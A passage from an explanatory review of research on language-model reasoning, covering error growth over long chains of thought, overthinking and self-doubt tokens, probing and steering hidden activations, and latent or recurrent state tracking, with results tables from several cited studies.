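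*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) argues that steps become less reliable as a chain grows, because the model spreads its attention over more text and retrieves its earlier states less accurately. In the paper's formula, the chance of an error at step *d* is a base rate plus an amount proportional to *d*. For GPT-4o, the fitted base rate is 2 percent, and each step adds 0.1 percentage points. That gives a 50 percent chance of completing 22 steps without an error, compared with 64 percent if the rate stayed at 2 percent.

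The main test was a puzzle in which the model had to turn one arrangement into another by swapping neighbours. GPT-4o solved 78 percent of puzzles that needed 10 swaps and 34 percent of those that needed 30. Across 12 models, accuracy fell to 50 percent at 19 to 31 swaps, depending on the model.

These results compare different problems rather than different lengths of reasoning on the same problem, and puzzles that need more swaps are also harder to plan. When the prompt encouraged the models to reason at greater length on the same puzzles, accuracy rose by 0.6 to 1.2 points, which is small enough to be noise. If longer reasoning seriously hurt accuracy, accuracy should have fallen, provided that the prompt did lengthen the reasoning.

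Guo and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on solutions of the best length, and it improved by only 0.9 points. They take this as a sign of an architectural limit, but a test with one small model and 5,000 training examples can't establish that.

The attention measurements are indirect too. In five open-weight models, more scattered attention was correlated with lower accuracy (−0.68 to −0.74), but both change as puzzles get harder. The researchers estimate that the measured scattering accounts for only about 11 percent of the rise in errors that their formula requires. Results on other tasks also rule out a general limit of 20 or 30 steps. Qwen3-14B solved nearly all of Xin's problems with 24 swaps, where the prompt listed the swaps and the model only had to apply them.

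### Distraction and self-doubt

If irrelevant material causes the losses, adding more of it to a prompt should lower accuracy further. Gema and colleagues found this in their counting tasks, where more distractors led to longer traces and lower accuracy. In the traces they read, models discussed the distractors, then the simple answer, then the distractors again. The models seemed to be working toward an answer that used everything in the prompt.

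Irrelevant text alone is not enough to produce a loss, since accuracy held up on GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to word problems. The distractor may have to look like the real problem. When Gema and colleagues worded the counting questions like famous paradoxes, o3 did better with more distractors under controlled budgets. They suggest that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so o3 was less likely to treat a trivial question as a difficult one. The student solutions in *SLMJury* are similar, since they are plausible reasoning about the question the model has to judge.

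Another explanation is that words such as "wait" and "however" start a new round of checking. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied these words in a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Wrong responses contained twice as many of them as correct ones. When the researchers inserted a single "wait" into responses that had none, the probability of another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions.

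If such doubts often overturned right answers, suppressing the words that express them should make the model more accurate. When Ding and colleagues suppressed those words on MATH-500, accuracy stayed about the same and responses became roughly 1,000 tokens shorter. In this model, the words mostly caused overthinking, unless they corrected about as many answers as they spoiled. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), also cites evidence that reflection mostly confirms the answer a model already has. Reversals like the change from 220 to 198 do occur, but they seem to be a small share of the checking models do.

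### Do the answers just become more random?

Ghosal and colleagues suggest that forced thinking makes a model's answers more varied without improving its reasoning. They illustrate this by treating answers as points on a line, with the model's answers and the reward both following bell curves. Let *Δ* be the distance between the centres of the two curves and *V* the sum of their variances. The average reward is

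exp(−*Δ*² / 2*V*) / √(2π*V*).

This is highest when *V* equals *Δ*². If the model's typical answer is far from the right one, more variation helps because some answers land closer to it. Once *V* exceeds *Δ*², more variation only spreads the answers further apart.

In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, answers became more varied after each forced continuation, and the variation rose steeply as accuracy fell. But a model that goes from usually right to often wrong will tend to give more varied answers whatever the cause, so the measurement describes the decline more than it explains it. Answers to mathematics problems also don't lie on a line where a near miss earns part of the reward.

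Sampling several independent traces gives some evidence about the cause. With a total budget of 16,000 tokens, voting (taking the most common answer from several traces) was up to 22 percent more accurate than forcing one trace to continue. Voting works only if the right answer is common among the traces, so the models could often solve these problems within a shorter trace and lost the answer when forced to continue. But voting also helps models that don't overthink, so the full gain doesn't measure the harm from continuing.

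### More effort in newer models

Two experiments with recent frontier models found no decline at high effort. *FutureSim* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on forecasting world events at all five of its effort settings. Accuracy improved up to the second-highest setting, and the highest brought no further gain. In *WybeCoder* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude 4.5 models wrote programs together with proofs of correctness. Their success rates kept rising as computation increased by several orders of magnitude.

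Neither result rules out harmful overthinking in these models. GPT-5.5 used many more tool calls at high effort, so it also had more information. A program can check the proofs a model writes, which helps keep the model from abandoning correct ones. Both experiments also report overall success, which can rise even if a model abandons some right answers, as long as it corrects more wrong ones.

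## Can a model's activations hold a more accurate state than its text?

A model that copies a false line or overturns a right answer may still have the correct information in its activations. If this happens often, answering directly from the activations could be more reliable than writing the state down. Researchers test whether the information is there by reading facts from the activations with probes, or by changing the activations and checking whether the answer changes.

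### Training and testing a probe

A linear probe takes the activations at one token and one layer, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results and a constant. It then turns the total into the probability of a fact, such as that the apple is in box 2:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*))).

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is the constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* on examples with known answers and leaves the language model unchanged. The researcher then tests the probe on new examples.

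A probe can score well without detecting what it is meant to detect. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, trained probes on chains of thought from two models and guarded against two ways this could happen. Tokens in the same chain have similar activations, so the researchers never used the same chain for both training and testing. A probe might also detect only how far along the chain a token is, so they trained a second set of probes after shuffling the labels among tokens at the same position. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the second set scored about 0.55 and 0.53 for the two models, compared with 0.84 and 0.80 for the original probes.

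Even when a probe passes these checks, the model may not use the information the probe reads. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested CodeLlama-13B on short texts about objects in seven boxes. After an instruction to remove a jar from box 2, probes could read the removal at the word "jar" and, more accurately, at the box number. The researchers then erased the part of the activations that the probe was reading. Erasing it at "jar" in the early layers made the model list the jar again, but erasing it at the box number did not, so the model was relying on the less accurate signal.

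### When the probe is right and the answer is wrong

In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models on ACPBench-Hard, a set of planning problems with formal rules, such as working out which facts change after an action or whether a fact can ever become true. They trained a probe on the models' activations to predict whether a proposed answer was valid, then compared its predictions with the models' own judgements of the same answers.

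The probe was right 66 percent of the time, and the models were right 50 percent of the time. In 32 percent of samples, the probe was right and the model's output was wrong. The other cells of the table can be calculated from the published figures.

| | Model's output right | Model's output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 34% | 32% |
| Probe wrong | 16% | 18% |

The output was right and the probe wrong half as often as the reverse. The probe had also been trained on labelled examples of this exact judgement, which gave it an advantage. Huang and colleagues don't describe the training split or any control for the probe, so its score could partly reflect features of the questions that have little to do with planning.

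The models may also have scored lower because of how the researchers asked for their judgements. On problems about the effects of an action, which come closest to state tracking, the probe was right 88 percent of the time. The published figures imply that the models' own judgements were right at most 55 percent of the time. Yet models correctly answered 85 percent of the benchmark's ordinary yes-or-no questions about such effects, although that figure may cover a different set of models.

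If the activations held a correct judgement that the output lost, probing them should help predict which failures extra information can fix. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving a model a verified list of what was reachable. They expected the list to help most where both the probe and the output had been wrong, because there the model seemed to lack the information. The list corrected 14.3 percent of those cases and 12.2 percent of the cases where only the output had been wrong, which is not a meaningful difference.

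This study is about judging a proposed answer, not keeping a state up to date. Its results also combine direct answers with written reasoning, so they can't show which makes better use of the activations.

### Steering a direct answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas changed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They tested the models on 9,120 questions from 25 tasks, including arithmetic word problems, logic puzzles and tracking shuffled objects. Each model answered every question once with a chain of thought and once directly.

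They then copied the activations from each token of the chain, one at a time, into the last position of the direct prompt at a late layer. If the model answered correctly, they labelled those activations "recovering", and otherwise "failed". About 17 percent of the activations were recovering for Llama and 28 percent for Qwen.

For each question, let *R* be the average of the recovering activations and *F* the average of the failed ones. The researchers calculated the direction

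*R* − 0.5*F*

and turned the activations at the end of the direct prompt to point that way, without changing their overall size. They did this once, before the model wrote anything. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Llama direct | Llama written | Llama steered | Qwen direct | Qwen written | Qwen steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 tasks | 46 | 69 | 85 | 52 | 77 | 86 |
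| GSM8K word problems | 9 | 85 | 86 | 20 | 90 | 83 |
| Similar films | 63 | 53 | 86 | 66 | 60 | 94 |
| Humorous name edits | 71 | 62 | 93 | 54 | 51 | 89 |
| 3 shuffled objects | 33 | 63 | 86 | 27 | 82 | 85 |
| 5 shuffled objects | 16 | 58 | 72 | 19 | 84 | 77 |
| 7 shuffled objects | 16 | 45 | 56 | 13 | 74 | 62 |

Steered answers averaged 19 tokens, compared with 197 for Llama's written reasoning and 245 for Qwen's. They were more accurate than written reasoning on 24 of the 25 tasks for Llama and 19 for Qwen. The tasks that improved include choosing a similar film and finding a humorous edit of a name, on which both models were less accurate with written reasoning than when answering directly.

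However, finding the direction requires a full chain of thought for the same question, a separate test of each token in it, and the correct answer. Without these, the method mostly stops working. Averaging the directions for all the questions in a task gave an accuracy of 46 percent for Llama and 50 percent for Qwen, no better than answering directly. A program trained to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone also brought no improvement.

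Using the correct answer creates a further problem, because activations can produce it without containing anything about how to solve the question. If the answer to a multiple-choice question is B, any activations that make the model write "B" count as recovering. A typical chain has well over a hundred tokens to try, so the activations from some of them will probably produce the right letter by luck. The average of those activations might do no more than make the model write "B".

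Steering toward the average of the failed activations gives some support to this explanation. It lowered accuracy on true-or-false logic problems to 7 percent for Llama and 13 percent for Qwen. If the activations lacked only the solution, the models should have guessed and scored about 50 percent. But the failed group also includes activations that produced no readable answer, so missing answers may partly explain the low scores. A better test would be to build a direction from activations that led to one particular wrong answer and check whether steering along it produces that answer.

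The arithmetic results are harder to explain this way, because a model is unlikely to get the right number by luck. But the steered models wrote out short calculations on the arithmetic problems, averaging 39 tokens for Llama on GSM8K. Llama also wrote 37 to 51 tokens on the shuffled-object tasks. These results show that a model can often reach the right answer with much less text if it starts from activations that someone chose using the answer key. Because the models still wrote some text, the results don't compare purely internal tracking with written tracking.

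### Gathering facts when the question arrives

Tang and colleagues studied how models track objects without writing anything. In their task, a text lists what each box contains, describes someone adding, removing or moving objects, and ends with a question about one box. The researchers looked for a running record, which would mean that the model's activations held the contents of every box before the question.

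The researchers trained probes for 100 objects on the activations just before the answer. One set predicted which box held each object, and another predicted whether the object was in the box the question asked about. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes for which box held the object were right less than 30 percent of the time in CodeLlama-13B, compared with about 12 percent for guessing. The probes for whether it was in the box in question were right almost 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

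If the model had instead worked through the changes to that one box in order, layer by layer, the box's earlier contents should have been easiest to read in earlier layers, but they weren't. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant facts in parallel once it knows which box the question is about. Linear probes can miss information stored in a more complicated form, so these results are strong but not final evidence against a running record.

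Other training can produce a state in a model's activations. Tang and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes could read the state of the board from the activations of models trained on Othello moves.

Gathering works for these boxes because each instruction names the object it affects. The instructions in Xin's letter swaps name boxes instead of letters, so gathering doesn't work there, and direct answers fell to chance.

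The method makes errors even with named objects. CodeLlama's signal for a removed object is attached to the object and not to its box, so the model would be expected to ignore the same object in another box too. Tang and colleagues tested this with texts in which two boxes each held a pill and an instruction removed one pill. When asked about the other box, CodeLlama left out the remaining pill 56 percent of the time, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B did so 27 percent of the time. Erasing the removal signal at one layer corrected about three quarters of these errors in both models.

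Tang and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought helps because the model then only has to keep such signals over shorter stretches of text. They didn't test written reasoning, so their results don't show whether the same models would have tracked the boxes better by reasoning in text.

### Keeping a total without writing it

The most direct comparison of internal and written tracking is in *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), where the same 18 models answered the same 60 questions both ways. Each question says how many points three people start with, lists three, five or seven gains, losses or transfers, and asks for one person's final total.

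In the direct version, the models were told to give only the final number and were allowed 16 tokens. In the written version, they were told to work step by step, with the answer on the last line, and were allowed 512 tokens. Average accuracy was 31.7 percent without written steps and 88.0 percent with them. The models could do the arithmetic, since they got 84.9 percent of separate one-step problems right.

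All 18 models did better with written steps. Across 1,080 pairs of answers, writing out the steps turned 615 wrong answers right and only 7 right answers wrong. A few models still did well when answering directly.

| Model | Direct, out of 60 | Written, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49 | 60 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31 | 60 |
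| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 60 |

The low Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet scores are weak evidence about internal tracking, because these models often started to explain their answer despite the instruction and ran out of tokens. This happened on 45 of Opus's answers and all 60 of Sonnet's. Two small open-weight models also ran out of tokens on most questions. Without these four models, the averages are 39 percent for direct answers and 85 percent for written ones, so truncation explains only a small part of the gap.

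The researchers set GPT-5.2's reasoning effort to "none", and its responses reported no reasoning tokens. Its 56 correct answers are therefore good evidence that a model can combine several updates without writing them down. But it correctly answered only 21 of 140 questions with 10 to 100 updates, and no model got more than 2 of 20 right at any length of 50 or more updates.

These questions are also easier than swapping letters in one respect, because the order of a person's gains and losses doesn't affect the total. A model can add them all to the starting value without working out each intermediate total. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the final answers don't show whether a model kept a running total or calculated it at the end.

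Some errors came from attributing updates to the wrong person. In a further test, the researchers asked for the totals of one, two or four people. In some questions those people's points changed, and in others only other people's points did. GPT-5.2 answered all 60 questions of each kind correctly. Llama 3.3 70B got 53 of 60 right when the totals stayed at their starting values, but only 4 of 60 when they changed.

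### Thoughts outside the visible text

Some architectures carry a state forward without adding it to the text. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason while it reads the question. The model processes a few tokens at a time. After each group, a small added network uses the activations from a late layer to write a short thought, such as "tails" after someone flips a coin that showed heads. Another network compresses the thought into a fixed number of activations, which the model adds to the next group of tokens at an early layer.

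The thought therefore influences everything that follows but never becomes part of the context. Like a token in a chain of thought, it brings a result from the top of the network back to the bottom. Amos and colleagues train the thoughts on correct intermediate states, placing each state at the first point in the question where the model could work it out.

They compared this method with direct answers and an ordinary chain of thought by fine-tuning a separate copy of a small Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, for each. The tasks were to track a two-valued state through a series of flips and to track several whole-number variables that depend on one another. The models trained on sequences of up to 10, 20 or 40 updates, then answered questions about sequences from that length up to 100 updates.

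| Task and longest training sequence | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Thinking states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips, 10 updates | 54.7% | 12.4% | 98.4% |
| Flips, 20 updates | 57.5% | 38.1% | 99.0% |
| Flips, 40 updates | 59.6% | 64.4% | 100% |
| Variables, 10 updates | 2.2% | 6.8% | 33.8% |
| Variables, 20 updates | 2.2% | 35.5% | 87.2% |
| Variables, 40 updates | 2.2% | 87.8% | 97.7% |

Every method reached 100 percent accuracy on sequences of the lengths it trained on. Thinking states generalized much better to longer sequences, especially when the training sequences were short. One likely reason is that each update is the same small operation wherever it occurs, whereas a model using chain of thought has to write a longer chain than any it saw in training.

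Chain of thought scored 12.4 percent on flips, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two values. This suggests that many chains broke down, perhaps by stopping too early or giving no usable answer. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence of a failure to extend the written procedure to new lengths than of a general inability to track states in text.

Thinking states also rely partly on text, because the thoughts are words. They differ from a chain of thought mainly in that the model produces each thought at the point where the state changes, and the thought doesn't lengthen the context. Their advantage didn't extend to GSM8K, where they scored 42.2 percent, compared with 34.1 percent for direct answers and 60.5 percent for a chain of thought. On questions that require combining two facts, thinking states and a chain of thought were about equally accurate.

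Looped transformers do intermediate computation without writing it out, by running the same block of layers several times before producing a token. A block of 4 layers that runs 8 times gives 32 layers of serial computation. Amos and colleagues describe a 2025 version by Geiping and colleagues in which the number of repetitions can vary, but did not test it, so their results don't show how looping compares with tracking state in text.

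### Errors inside a recurrent state

A recurrent model updates a state and passes it to the next step, so an error in its activations can persist just as an error in text can. Suppose a model stores a running total as a number in its activations, and the stored value is too high by *δ*. If the model adds the next amount *u* to a true total *s*, it gets

(*s* + *δ*) + *u* = (*s* + *u*) + *δ*.

If every update to a state held in activations adds a new random error, the errors build up. For example, if the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1 per step (an invented figure), the total error after 25 steps has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √25 = 0.5. A model that rounds to a whole number only at the end would then get the wrong total about 32 percent of the time.

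An update can prevent this by also correcting the state. If the model rounds the total to the nearest whole number after every step, it removes each small error before the next step adds another. With the same figures, the chance of a wrong total after 25 steps falls to about 0.001 percent. Written numbers get this correction automatically, because the model has to choose definite tokens. The thoughts in thinking states do too, which may be an advantage over passing on unrounded activations.

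Rounding can't fix an error that produces another valid state. If the model misreads a gain of 2 as a gain of 3, the total is exactly 1 too high. The mistake stays until the model goes back to the instructions or an update replaces the wrong value, as with a copied error in text.
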